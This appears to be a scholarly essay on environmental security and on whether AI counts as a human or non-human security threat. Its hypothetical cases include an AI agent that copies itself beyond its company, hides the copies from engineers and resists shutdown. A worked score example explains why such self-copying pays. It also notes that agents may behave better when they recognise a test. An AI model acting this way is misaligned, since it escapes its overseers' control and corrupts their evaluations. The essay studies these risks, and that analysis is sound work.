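Dyer (2001), in *Environmental security and international relations*, disagreed with Deudney's conclusion. He mentioned the argument only briefly and challenged its assumptions instead of answering the four differences one by one. Deudney had kept the traditional meaning of national security and shown that environmental problems did not fit it. Dyer agreed that they did not fit, but thought the traditional meaning was at fault. He argued that a full conception of security must cover whatever makes people insecure, and that environmental change clearly does. He suggested that the concept of environmental security might eventually "enclose" the discipline of international relations, so that scholars would study states within an environmental perspective instead of adding the environment to a list of concerns about states. He acknowledged that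 this would be difficult, and that the new kind of security might need powerful states to provide it, which would bring back the problem he hoped to escape.

The difference in type is the weakest of Deudney's four. It depends partly on how people talk, which has changed. By 2020, some people did think of disease as a threat to security. His worry that the word "security" would come to cover everything is better founded, but a threshold of severity such as Owen's largely addresses it.

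Deudney was right about the facts on scope and source, and Dyer agreed with him that climate change makes a territorial view of the environment untenable. This counts against *national* security as a frame, but not against human security or a policy aimed at protecting humanity as a whole. Deudney also overstated the contrast a little. Fallout from a nuclear war would cross borders too, and Dyer noted that the effects of environmental change, and people's capacity to adapt to them, vary a good deal from place to place.

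Environmental change still differs from an enemy's threat in intention. Dyer himself wrote that the environment does not play the part of a threatening "other", and that human activities threaten it. But people do cause climate change, which makes it an agent-caused threat in Floyd's sense. An oil company may know the consequences of its emissions, but it isn't trying to flood anyone. A government can tax, regulate or sue the company, but military deterrence is of little use against harm that no one intends.

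Deudney's point about organisations has also held up. Hendrix and Bazilian restated it in 2020 but drew the opposite lesson. He wanted to keep environmental policy away from institutions built for war, while they wanted to rebuild those institutions. The difference in organisations is a practical obstacle that governments could reduce through reform, but the difference in intention will remain because a drought has no motive.

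### A danger to people

People who speak of environmental security may mean that environmental change harms people directly, that it causes wars, or that the environment itself needs protection. These claims require different evidence, and someone can accept one and reject the others.

The claim about direct harm is the easiest to establish. Barnett cites a 1997 United Nations figure of 25,000 deaths a day from water-borne disease. Such deaths are a harm whether or not they lead to war, and COVID-19 killed people in countries at peace. Critics accept that these deaths occur but question whether the word "security" adds anything to "public health" or "development". Barnett thinks it does, provided it means the security of people. In his account, the most insecure are poor people in the global South who are exposed to floods, droughts and dirty water, and strategists in rich countries tend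 to notice them only as possible refugees or rebels.

### A cause of war

The claim about war requires the least change to traditional thinking. A defence ministry can accept it without changing its idea of a threat, because the danger is still organised violence and the environment is only one of its causes.

The best-known work on how environmental change might lead to conflict is by the Canadian political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon. *On the Threshold* (Homer-Dixon, 1991) describes several possible routes. Refugees might destabilise the countries that receive them, states might fight over dwindling water, and falling food production might set city against countryside or herders against farmers. Four connected effects of environmental change could lead to these conflicts: lower agricultural output, economic decline, displacement, and the breakdown of established social relations.

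Three years later Homer-Dixon (1994) reported in *Environmental Scarcities and Violent Conflict* that an international project of case studies had found scarcities of farmland, water and forests already contributing to violence in many parts of the developing world. He expected more of this violence in the coming decades, usually "sub-national, persistent, and diffuse". In Barnett's summary of Homer-Dixon's later work at the University of Toronto, when a resource runs short, an elite typically takes control of what is left and poorer people move to more fragile land, where the process may start again. The Toronto research also found that scarcity rarely contributes directly to wars between states, although fear of such wars had drawn defence ministries to the subject.

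Deudney had already given reasons to doubt that such wars were likely. States can usually buy resources more cheaply than they can conquer them, and industry can find substitutes for many materials. Shared rivers often give neighbours a reason for restraint, because dams are expensive and easy to destroy. A country ruined by environmental damage would lose much of its capacity to attack anyone. He recognised exceptions, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, which set a very large army against a tiny state with huge oil reserves.

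The political scientist Marc Levy made the main objection to Homer-Dixon's method in 1995. All the cases had involved violence, so Levy argued that Homer-Dixon had chosen them to confirm what he already assumed. Suppose that 20 districts have severe water shortages and 20 have plenty of water, and that fighting breaks out in five of each. A researcher who visits only the five dry districts with fighting will find scarcity every time, and may be able to describe how the wells failed and herders and farmers began to fight. But fighting broke out in a quarter of both the dry and the wet districts, so the shortage did not raise the risk.

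Levy wanted researchers to compare places with similar conditions and different levels of violence. Barnett doubted that anyone could find two places similar enough, and thought Levy was still too interested in violence. He preferred to study places where people under the same pressure did not fight. His example was the Okavango River, which Angola, Botswana and Namibia share. In 1994, as tension over scarce water grew, the three countries set up a joint commission that had managed the river peacefully up to the time he wrote. Barnett also objected that researchers in this field almost always expected people in poor countries to turn violent and rarely asked whether people in rich ones would.

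Another dispute concerned Homer-Dixon's definition of scarcity, which covered unequal distribution as well as a shrinking or overstretched supply. In a Wilson Center review of *Violent Environments*, a book critical of Homer-Dixon, the reviewer allowed that this definition might be flawed but complained that the book's contributors had gone too far the other way by concentrating on distribution and neglecting population growth and environmental damage.

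Despite Levy's objection, the case studies are useful for showing how scarcity contributes to violence in a particular place, but Homer-Dixon's forecast of an upsurge also needed evidence of how often it does. Later studies of larger samples have mostly not provided it. Arnall (2023), in *Climate change and security research*, reviewed this work and found it largely inconclusive for short periods, although some long-term historical studies link climatic change to large-scale crises. One study of East Africa over 50 years found that climate variations played little part in conflict, but that severe droughts helped to drive refugees across borders. Another, of refugee flows across 157 countries from 2006 to 2015, found a robust link between climatic shocks, conflict and asylum seeking only for the years from 2010 to 2012.

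### The environment as the thing to protect

In the first two claims, the environment is a source of danger, and people or states are the referent object. The third claim reverses this by treating the environment as the thing that needs protection. A non-human thing that needs protection, such as a coral reef dying in warm water, differs from a non-human threat, such as a virus.

Dyer thought it possible to imagine the global environment as the referent object, but doubted that it had political or moral standing apart from the interests that political actors invest in it. Petri (2025), in *Reclaiming Human Security in an Age of Global Fragility*, argues that human security should stop centring on humans. She proposes a "zoe-centered" security that covers people, other living beings and the systems that sustain them. *Zoe* is the philosopher Rosi Braidotti's term for the vital force of life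 beyond the human.

Petri argues that much harm is structural, meaning that social and economic arrangements cause it without any single attacker. Much of it is also slow, as when toxic waste or a changing climate injures people over generations. Policies that wait for a crisis will miss such harm, so security should mean the capacity to sustain life over time. Because human life depends on ecosystems, no community can be secure if the biosphere around it collapses. Petri concludes that securing humans requires securing "life itself", and that governments should think less about protecting passive subjects and more about how people, institutions and environments coexist.

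Petri also suggests how this might work in practice. A national strategy could require "more-than-human impact assessments" of a policy's effects on ecosystems, marginalised groups and future generations. Regional bodies could set up ecological corridors that protect wildlife and reduce displacement. Early-warning systems could combine data on water and land use with local communities' knowledge. She counts technologies as part of security, and wants mandatory audits of algorithms that help officials manage refugees, direct police or allocate resources.

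Petri's step from human dependence on nature to equal concern for it is doubtful. If people need forests and rivers to survive, a government has good reason to protect them, but for people's sake. Floyd's human-centred view leads to much the same policy. To show that a forest deserves protection for its own sake, Petri needs Braidotti's ethical claim that all life has a value humans should respect, and readers who don't share it will accept only the human-centred version. A life-centred approach also needs a rule for conflicts between human and non-human life. Few people would object, for example, if a health ministry eradicated malaria-carrying mosquitoes from a city. Petri wants security to serve both kinds of life, but does not say how to choose when protecting one harms the other.

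### What the language of security achieved

The first Clinton administration declared environmental security a national security issue in 1993. The Pentagon gained a deputy under secretary for the subject, and Dyer reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency studied the spread of water hyacinth in Lake Victoria. According to Floyd's *Security and the Environment* (2010), environmental security had vanished from the government's agenda by the end of the George W. Bush administrations. Deudney's doubt about whether the urgency would last looks justified, although a change of president probably contributed as much to the decline as public boredom.

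The United Nations Security Council held its first debate on the security implications of climate change in April 2007. The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten elected ones, and it can authorise sanctions or force. Based on securitization theory, one would expect the states in greatest danger to press hardest for the Council's involvement. These include small island states such as Tuvalu and the Maldives, which could lose much of their territory to the sea.

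Arias (2022), in *Who Securitizes*, tested this expectation and found the reverse. She used a machine-learning model to examine every speech on climate change at the annual meetings of the General Assembly from 1970 to 2014. The permanent five were 5.4 percentage points more likely than other states to securitize climate change, and small island states were 6.4 points less likely, according to her summary of the study for Columbia University's school of international affairs. Security concerns made up a little over 15% of the climate debate, and Arias concluded that the debate as a whole was not securitized.

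She attributes this to control of the agenda. If climate change moves from the General Assembly, where every state has a seat, to the Security Council, power over the issue shifts from the wider membership to the Council's members. Island states want attention, but they also care about development, human rights and international law, and they have no permanent seat on the Council from which to defend those concerns.

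The pattern is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. Great powers may talk about security more often on any subject, because they have large armed forces and interests in many regions. The permanent five also disagree among themselves. In December 2021 Russia blocked a resolution that defined climate change as a threat to international peace and security, even though it would have gained power along with the other permanent members. Arias answers that the permanent members also worry about the Council's legitimacy and hesitate to take over an issue when most states object.

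The result depends heavily on what counts as securitizing. Island states described rising seas as a danger, but according to Arias, not in a way that suggested a role for the Security Council. Counting any statement that a country's survival is at stake may give a different result. According to the abstract of *Securitising Climate Change* (2025), Pacific island states influenced the global response by securitizing the issue at the United Nations. Rasheed (2023) studies how small island states have taken part in Security Council debates, which Arias's study of General Assembly speeches does not cover. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, asked people and language models to classify texts from 14 political science studies. They included Arias's study as a hard case because even specialists find climate securitization difficult to define.

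A Security Council role might bring money and attention. Arias points to HIV/AIDS, which received far more of both after the Council took it up in 2000, while its economic and human rights aspects became less prominent. She contrasts it with malaria, tuberculosis and Ebola, which she says the Council did not take up. Ebola is a poor example, because in 2014 the Council declared the outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security.

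Critics feared that securitization would make policy worse. Martin (2022), in *Climate Change and Global Security*, lists the usual concerns, including greater executive power, secrecy, state violence and the suspension of individual rights. Arnall's review suggests that governments have mostly done neither what advocates hoped nor what critics feared. The US Department of Defense published many reports on climate risk but used them only selectively in its planning. The European Union responded to the prospect of climate migrants with its existing border system. In Mexico, the fight against drug cartels left little room for another security problem, and the Indian government dismissed alarming talk of climate security as a Western tactic to obtain binding limits on emissions. Officials who describe climate change as an existential threat have tended to propose fairly ordinary measures.

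### Why intelligence agencies might do less

A week after taking office in 2021, President Biden put climate change at the centre of US national security and ordered an intelligence estimate of its implications. Many analysts wanted a larger reform that would make the intelligence agencies rely more on public information and work closely with outside researchers. Rovner (2021), in *Think Small*, argued that this reform would make the agencies worse at their own job and add little to anyone's understanding of the climate.

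In Rovner's view, the ability to steal secrets distinguishes an intelligence agency. Climate scientists publish nearly everything that matters about global warming, and intelligence analysts are unlikely to improve on it. In the 1990s the CIA produced environmental analyses that duplicated the work of academics and the Environmental Protection Agency. Such duplication wastes policymakers' time and tempts politicians to use the authority of intelligence to win public arguments. Rovner also expected the agencies' skills in secret collection to decay, and climate scientists to have little reason to join or stay if the work resembled a university job. The World Health Organization needs to keep its distance from spies if governments are to trust it.

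Rovner still wanted the agencies to cover these subjects, but by answering narrower questions where public data are scarce. Spies can discover the intentions of governments responding to a virus or climate change, even though the virus and the climate have none. A diplomat preparing for climate talks with China might ask what Xi Jinping privately thinks of American proposals, who advises him, and whether those advisers disagree. During a pandemic, a government may hide how many of its soldiers are ill or how the outbreak began.

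Rovner agrees with Hendrix and Bazilian that the security apparatus is better suited to dealing with armed opponents than with carbon dioxide or viruses. They disagree about whether to change the apparatus or give most of the work to others. Rovner's division of labour is persuasive for climate change, where satellite and weather station data and decades of published research are open to everyone. It is less persuasive for the first weeks of an outbreak, when one government may hold the only case records, leaving outside scientists almost nothing to analyse.

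## Whether AI is a human or a non-human threat

People who call AI a "non-human threat" may mean that nobody wanted the damage, or only that software, not a person, directly caused it. If an AI agent switched off equipment at a power station and caused a blackout, the second meaning would apply even if an intruder had planned the whole thing. To find out whether the first applied, somebody would have to investigate intent, which is unnecessary with a virus or a drought. An intruder might have given the agent its instructions, the operator might have worded them carelessly, or the agent might have done something that nobody had asked for.

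### Three meanings of "non-human"

A threat may be non-human because no human causes it, because no human carries out the harmful act, or because no human intends the harm. An asteroid heading for Earth is non-human in all three senses. Warming from car exhaust is non-human only in the third sense, since people cause it by driving but hardly any driver intends to warm the planet. If a man trains his dog to attack a neighbour, the threat is non-human only in the second sense, since the man intends the harm but the dog carries out the attack.

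AI always has a human cause. People write the code, gather the data, decide what to reward in training and connect the finished system to power stations or bank accounts. Even if an AI system one day built its successor without any help, people would have built the first system in the chain. The chain might become too long to help much in assigning blame, but AI would still differ from asteroids, which have no human cause.

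Whether a human carries out the act is a matter of degree. A fraudster who asks a chatbot for a convincing email, reads it and sends it has done much of the work himself. If he gives an AI agent a list of pensioners and leaves it to write the messages, send them and answer the replies, he does less of the work but is just as much a fraudster. Machines have long carried out part of the act. Homing missiles, for example, steer themselves to their targets, and people don't usually call them a non-human threat.

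Human intent is present in some cases and absent in others. The relevant intent is the intent to cause harm, which is easy to confuse with other intentions. For example, suppose a power station operator uses an AI agent to cut costs and the agent blacks out the city. The operator is not an adversary, because the operator did not intend the blackout.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also separates "entity" from "intent", treating them as two of seven dimensions for describing a risk. An investigator can know that software carried out an attack without knowing whether anyone intended it.

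Security officials mostly want to know whether there is an enemy. For their purposes, a non-human threat is a danger whose immediate source is not a hostile person, group or state. A hostile person who works through a missile or an agent is still the source, so fraud committed with AI is a human threat. A blackout caused by an AI system is a non-human threat unless an intruder was behind it.

AI can appear in more than one place on a single list of threats. In *Human Security and Existential Threats*, Nurse discusses threats to human survival that people cause "whether intentionally or unintentionally". She groups AI in digital warfare with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which are used deliberately. She lists "uncontrolled emerging technology" under another heading, with unsustainable growth and widening inequality, which can arise without anyone intending them.

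### Four hypothetical cases

Four invented cases show how the meanings come apart.

- Spying: a state's intelligence service uses an AI system to break into the email accounts of a neighbouring country's ministers and summarise what they write.
- Faulty software: a hospital's dosing system reads patients' weights in pounds as if they were kilograms. It prescribes 2.2 times the correct dose, and several patients die before a nurse notices.
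- Competition: five electricity companies replace their control-room staff with AI agents. Each manager would rather keep the staff, but a company that keeps them has to charge more than its rivals. Ten years later nobody can run the grid by hand, and a fault that operators would once have fixed in an hour lasts a week.
- Unassigned goal: a company tells an agent to manage its computing budget. The agent copies itself to servers outside the company, hides the copies when engineers look for them, and takes up capacity that other firms need. Nobody told it to keep itself running.

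When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), analysts mostly divided AI risks into misuse, in which people use a system unethically, and accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this division drew attention to the last step before the harm, meaning the person who misused the system or the system that failed. They added a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions and how that situation shapes the technology.

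Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask how much the danger would have changed if one person or organisation had behaved differently. In cases of misuse or accident, a less malicious user or a more careful engineer could have reduced it considerably, but in a structural case it would have stayed about the same. They compare structural cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. A careful engineer would have caught the hospital's error. But if one of the five electricity managers had kept the control-room staff, customers would have moved to the other four companies, and the grid would have become just as dependent on the agents.

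The table adds Floyd's division of threats into agent-intended, agent-caused and agent-lacking.

| Case | Human cause | Human carries out the act | Human intends the harm | Origin of the threat | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spying | Yes | Partly | Yes | Agent-intended | Misuse |
| Faulty software | Yes | No | No | Agent-caused | Accident |
| Competition | Yes | Yes | No | Agent-caused | Structural |
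| Unassigned goal | Yes | No | No | Agent-caused, or perhaps agent-intended | Accident |

The competition case is the opposite of what "non-human threat" usually suggests, because managers sign every contract and dismiss every operator themselves, though none of them wants the result. No AI system has to malfunction until the very end.

None of the cases is agent-lacking, because people built every system involved. The last case is harder to classify. In *When Is Securitization Morally Required*, Floyd defines an agent-intended threat as the deliberate work of "one agent", without specifying that the agent must be human. Floyd was surely thinking of people, but the literal definition could include an AI agent if such a system can intend anything. If it cannot, the threat is agent-caused, and the question is whether the developers should have foreseen it.

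"Accident" may also sound too innocent for some of these cases. In an online discussion, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), one participant suggested that harm from negligence lies between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that "accident" already implies blame when applied to a product. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes were accidents, for example, and people blame Boeing for them. Floyd's term "agent-caused" avoids this dispute because it covers both obliviousness and neglect.

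Real events can fit more than one category. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, which commentators at first blamed on poor machine vision. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had turned the brake off. The engineers worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The crash was an accident, disabling the brake looks like neglect, and the pressure on the engineers was structural.

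The faulty software and the unassigned goal have the same answers in all three columns about humans, but they are different dangers. The dosing system will repeat its mistake until somebody corrects it, while the agent changes what it does when engineers start to look for it. Questions about the people involved do not reveal this difference.

### AI as a tool

The simplest view is that AI is a tool, so the threat is always the people who make or use it. This view fits the spying case, and much early work on AI and security concentrated on similar cases. The best-known example is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and two dozen co-authors. It covers attacks on computers, on people and property, and on political life. One risk it describes is that AI could remove a limit that had protected potential victims. A fraudster who studies each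 target and writes a personal message can deal with only a few people, whereas an automated system can do this for thousands.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) covers only threats from people who use AI maliciously, so it does not show that all threats from AI are of this kind. It excludes indirect effects such as mass unemployment, as well as races in which competitors neglect safety without meaning any harm, though it describes these dangers as real and urgent.

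The tool view is most convincing on responsibility. A company should not be able to escape blame by saying that its AI did something unexpected. In the Uber case, saying "the car failed to brake" would have been true but would have hidden the engineers' decision.

But being responsible for a danger is different from being the danger. The hospital's software supplier may owe the families compensation, but it would be odd for a government to treat the supplier as an enemy. In the competition case, people who hold the tool view have to blame five companies, their customers and probably the regulator, which is too broad a group to identify anyone in particular as the threat.

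Treating AI as a human threat is least helpful when an agent pursues a goal nobody gave it, because the people who would count as the threat are the ones trying to stop the agent. Fining the company may make the next company more careful, but it will not find hidden copies of the agent. Similarly, an owner may be legally liable for a dog that escapes and bites people, but someone still has to catch the dog.

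Security staff have to predict what the agent will do next, even if it hides its copies only because of how its developers trained it, as a defender of the tool view could argue. Counter-intelligence officers have to do the same with a human spy, whose behaviour is also shaped by upbringing and training.

### AI as a danger like climate change

On another view, AI is like climate change, a danger that people create without any of them being an enemy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe provide much of the reasoning. They want social scientists and historians to study AI because many of them already study harm that can arise without anyone planning it, such as climate change, segregation and war.

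Their historical example is the railways of 1914. According to a prominent account of the origins of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilise their armies completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still debate how much this mattered. If the account is right, the railways did harm even though they ran as intended and nobody misused them.

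AI might have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. AI could help a state track a rival's missiles and submarines that were previously safe from attack. The rival might then strike early in a crisis for fear of losing them, even if its aims were purely defensive. AI would have made such a war more likely even if no AI system was used in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe presented this scenario as an illustration and said its plausibility remained to be seen.

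The climate comparison also suits one meaning of "loss of control", the gradual loss of human power as societies come to depend on AI. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reports that some researchers use the phrase this way, while others mean a powerful system's sudden escape from a developer's laboratory, and still others mean losing control of systems already in use. Growing dependence, like the slow accumulation of carbon dioxide, involves no opponent, whereas a sudden escape could involve one. People who share a fear of "losing control" may therefore disagree about whether there would be anyone to fight.

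### AI agents as a third kind of threat

In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, testified to a US Senate subcommittee about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that would match or exceed people across a wide variety of mental tasks. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, drew on a paper that he had written with his colleague Joel Predd. The five problems were:

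- a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that disables the enemy's ability to reply in kind;
- a shift in the balance of power towards states that make better use of AGI;
- help for non-experts who want to build dangerous weapons;
- "artificial entities" that act on their own; and
- instability as countries and companies race to be first.

Four of these concern people and states that gain power or fear that others will, but with artificial entities, the AI system is itself one of the parties. Mitre said that an AGI might have enough autonomy and agency to count as "an independent actor on the global stage". It might break out of its developer's computers, operate across the internet and, in the extreme case, resist attempts to turn it off.

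An AI system can resist shutdown without being hostile. Suppose that an agent always chooses the action with the highest expected score, that finishing its task earns 100 points, and that there is a 20% chance that engineers will switch it off first. If it does nothing, its expected score is 80. If it copies itself elsewhere, it loses one point but removes the risk, so its expected score is 99. Developers could deter this with a penalty of more than 19 points if the agent were certain to be caught, but if it expected to be caught only one time in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 190. Real agents do not usually work from explicit scores, but training that rewards finished tasks can push their behaviour in the same direction.

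On this view, such an agent is neither a human enemy nor a natural hazard, because it can plan and adapt as an enemy does without being human. Adaptation alone would not set it apart from natural hazards. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics because the drug kills most of them and the survivors multiply, and rats can learn to avoid traps, but neither can find out what people plan to do and prepare for it. An AI agent with access to a company's network might read the engineers' messages and move its copies before the engineers started looking for them.

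"Independent" is too strong a word, however, because an agent needs computers, electricity and network connections, whose owners may be able to cut them off. It has no territory or population, and states do not recognise it. Its independence depends on how many copies exist, who controls the machines they run on, and whether the owners know the copies are there. Mitre was speaking about a possible future system, but an agent does not need to be an AGI to cause this kind of trouble. Planning round an obstacle and copying files require much less ability than matching people at most mental work.

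Officials who regard AI as a third kind of threat should still consider AI agents together with the states and companies around them. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that people need a way to coexist with AI in which they keep meaningful agency, and a global security architecture that keeps competing actors stable enough to build that coexistence. The word "coexistence" suggests that AI is more like a neighbour or rival than a natural hazard. But the paper makes coexistence depend on relations between competitors, and countries that distrust one another would find it hard to track an escaped agent across their borders.

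### Whether an adversary needs real intentions

An adversary, in the usual sense, is a person, group or state that intends harm and can adapt to defences. This definition excludes AI agents. Whether to extend it to them seems to depend on whether a machine can have intentions, which philosophers have debated for decades.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to proceed without settling this question first. Beginning with an article in 1971, he described three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, one works out how current will flow through its circuits, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, one relies on knowing how the program works. From the intentional stance, which anyone who plays against a chess computer ends up taking, one assumes that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and asks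 what a good player would do in its position.

Dennett went further and held that something has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, and that there is no deeper fact about whether it has them. John Searle, another American philosopher, disagreed, arguing that a computer could produce all the right answers without understanding anything, so it would have beliefs and intentions only in a figurative sense.

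A defender does not have to choose between them, and can instead ask whether treating the system as if it had a goal predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do. Saying that the hospital's dosing system reads pounds as kilograms is far more accurate than saying that it wants to poison patients, and it shows engineers how to repair the system. They may have no such description of the fault in the agent that hides its copies, so their best prediction may be that it will move to wherever they are not looking. The intentional stance therefore distinguishes these two cases, which looked alike in the table.

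It also shows that an agent can adapt to its pursuers without intending harm, although the usual definition of an adversary includes both. Even when engineers treat the agent as having goals, the goal that best explains its behaviour is to keep running, and the harm to other firms is a side effect. It is indifferent to them, as a polluting company may be to people downstream. Singer's formula multiplies capability by intent, and hostile intent here might be close to zero, so anyone who relied on the formula would overlook an opponent that was actively evading them.

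The intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, can also mislead. Language models learn from human writing and can produce fluent accounts of their own motives, so people may see a settled purpose in inconsistent behaviour. For example, an agent might hide its copies one day and report them to the engineers the next. Even an accurate prediction does not show that the agent deserves blame or would care about punishment.

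*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that gives some idea of how officials might reason. The organisers ran the same fictional crisis four times with different groups, about 50 players in all, including current and former government officials. The players acted as the president's senior security advisers and faced a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first the organisers did not tell them who was responsible.

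The players wanted very different responses depending on who was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If it was an AI agent that had escaped control, they thought the United States would need China's rapid help to lock down networks. They could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

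In the second half, the organisers revealed that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world, and that nobody knew their motives. The agents did not communicate. The players asked for a better understanding of the agents' motivations and psychology. Nobody would ask for that about a flood, so the players had adopted the intentional stance, although no one had suggested it by name.

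RAND's scenario probably encouraged the players to look for the agents' motives, since it was called "Robot Insurgency" and its agents were already taking over factories. The exercise shows how experienced people might think about such a crisis, but it provides no evidence that real agents have stable motives. The players also wanted some measures whoever the attacker was, such as stronger defences for critical infrastructure and the isolation of compromised data centres. The agents' psychology would make little difference to those measures.

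### Where the comparison with climate change breaks down

Deudney identifies four differences between organised violence and environmental damage: the type of threat, its scope and source, the degree of intention, and the organisations that respond. If the comparison between AI and climate change holds, AI should differ from organised violence in the same four ways.

The type of threat varies by case. A mistaken dose belongs with the diseases and accidents that Deudney did not want to call security threats, while spying has always been a security matter. An AI agent pursuing a goal nobody assigned it is harder to classify, because it breaks into computers and evades pursuit much as a hostile state's hackers would. RAND's players had to plan their first response without knowing whether they faced such an agent or a hostile state, an uncertainty that does not arise with natural threats such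 as drought.

An agent that copies itself across the internet resembles air pollution in scope, since both cross national borders, but their sources differ. Almost everyone contributes to greenhouse gas emissions, while a fairly small number of companies, most of the leading ones in the United States and China, train the most capable AI systems. Deudney's remark that the enemy is "we" fits the competition case, in which customers contribute by choosing the cheapest electricity, but a government trying to identify who had trained the most powerful systems would have a short list. The list grows longer once developers release systems that anyone can download and modify.

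Deudney also feared that the language of national security would lead people to look for foreign culprits. That temptation is stronger with AI than it was with deforestation, because the United States and China really are competing over AI. Mitre warned that countries might act on their perceptions of how close a rival was to AGI, correct or not.

AI threats are most mixed in whether the harm is intended. Some people misuse AI in order to cause harm, but in the hospital and on the electricity market the harm is a side effect, as it is with most pollution. The agent with an unassigned goal combines the two in an unusual way. It damages other firms as a side effect, but it deliberately hides its copies to keep them running.

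The response would also need a mixture of organisations. Preventing the hospital deaths is a job for engineers and inspectors. Finding an agent on other people's computers takes skills that cyber-defence agencies already have, so Deudney's warning about bodies designed for secrecy and war applies less here than it does to farming or waste. But those agencies could not do it alone. RAND's players observed that most AI expertise is in private companies and that officials would have to rely on the owners of affected networks for information.

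The comparison with natural hazards therefore holds for the competition case and fairly well for accidents, but it fails when the danger responds to the defence. The sea does not adapt to exploit a section of sea wall that engineers forgot to inspect, and the atmosphere does not change because scientists are measuring it. However, an AI agent that recognises a test may behave better during it, and its developers may then release it with too much confidence.

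Another, more encouraging difference is that a company can switch off an AI system within hours, provided that it knows where all the copies are and its customers can still manage without it. Carbon dioxide already in the air will go on warming the planet for centuries whatever governments decide.

### The label as a political choice

Some scholars would say that AI becomes a human or a non-human threat only when somebody with influence describes it as one. In the symposium on Floyd's book, the criminologist Ian Loader summarises the wider position in critical security studies as the view that security is a label people apply to a threat rather than a property of the threat. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) adds that a successful securitization shows only that the portrayal of something as a threat was persuasive.

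Calling an AI threat human or non-human could serve different interests. After a blackout, the power company might prefer to say that the AI had behaved unpredictably, because admitting that it had misconfigured the system would invite lawsuits. That account would make the cause sound non-human. A defence ministry might emphasise the possibility of a foreign attack, which would make the blackout sound like the work of an enemy, and a regulator might attribute it to negligence. Each account could be true of some part of the same chain of events.

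Loader compares this to an old dispute in his field about whether crime is a kind of behaviour or a category that people apply to only some harmful acts. He thinks one can accept that threats are real and still hold that the important issue is how people interpret and respond to them. Floyd similarly argues that securitizing a real threat is a political choice, though she insists that some threats exist whether or not anyone has named them. A government could, for example, recognise an escaped agent as a serious danger and still leave it to engineers and the ordinary courts.

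Some of what goes into the label is a matter of fact, however, such as whether an intruder gave the agent its instructions and whether the copies moved after the engineers began their search. RAND's exercise shows the harm a mistake could do. A president who blamed China for the work of an uncontrolled agent might send ships towards Taiwan and lose the help needed to stop the agent, whose behaviour would not depend on how many people believed the accusation.

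Even with the facts in hand, officials have to decide whether "adversary" should cover a system that adapts to them without wishing them harm, and whether to name the company or its software as the source of the danger. Their answers can reasonably differ by purpose. A court awarding damages needs the name of the company, while a team hunting for copies of the software needs to know how it reacts to being hunted. The label has the most influence in the first hours after an attack, when the facts are still missing and the first official to name a culprit may settle which ministry takes charge.

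## What studies of political texts find about the framing of AI

Officials also describe AI in strategies, executive orders and speeches, even when nothing has gone wrong. Researchers have begun to study who presents AI in these texts as an enemy's weapon and who presents it as a hazard to manage. Like securitization theory, these studies show how influential people describe a danger but do not measure how large it is.

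### How researchers analyse political texts

Discourse analysis is the study of how language presents a subject. Researchers choose a set of texts, called a corpus, and draw up a list of codes, which are labels for ideas such as "adversary" or "regulation". They attach the codes to passages, count them, and look for those that occur together. Suppose a senator says, "Our rivals will use these chips to build weapons." A coder might attach both "adversary" and "militarization" to the sentence. If those two codes often occur together in the senator's speeches and "regulation" rarely occurs, the senator is presenting AI mainly as a contest with an enemy.

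Coders need a rule for borderline passages. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* counts a passage as climate security if it presents the climate as a matter of security, conflict or instability, or as an issue for the UN Security Council. A warning about rising seas that mentions no security institution is a borderline case, and a warning that AI could end humanity is similarly hard to classify.

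Two people can apply the same rule differently, so researchers often have a second person code some of the passages. Simple agreement can mislead them. Suppose two coders each mark 10 of 100 passages as describing a threat, but have only 4 of those passages in common. They agree on 88 passages, the 4 that both marked and the 84 that neither did. If each had picked 10 passages at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, divides the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement:

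kappa = (88 − 82) / (100 − 82) = 0.33

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these coders have done poorly despite agreeing on 88% of the passages.

Texts about AI are hard to classify by the type of security they concern. For *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), two AI models sorted 883 AI policy documents by subject. Their classifications differed mainly over whether a document belonged under "safety and security" or "national security". Both categories included cybersecurity, and the national security category was meant for threats from states and similar strategic concerns. A policy on protecting power stations from hackers could reasonably fit either.

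### Threats and risks in American texts

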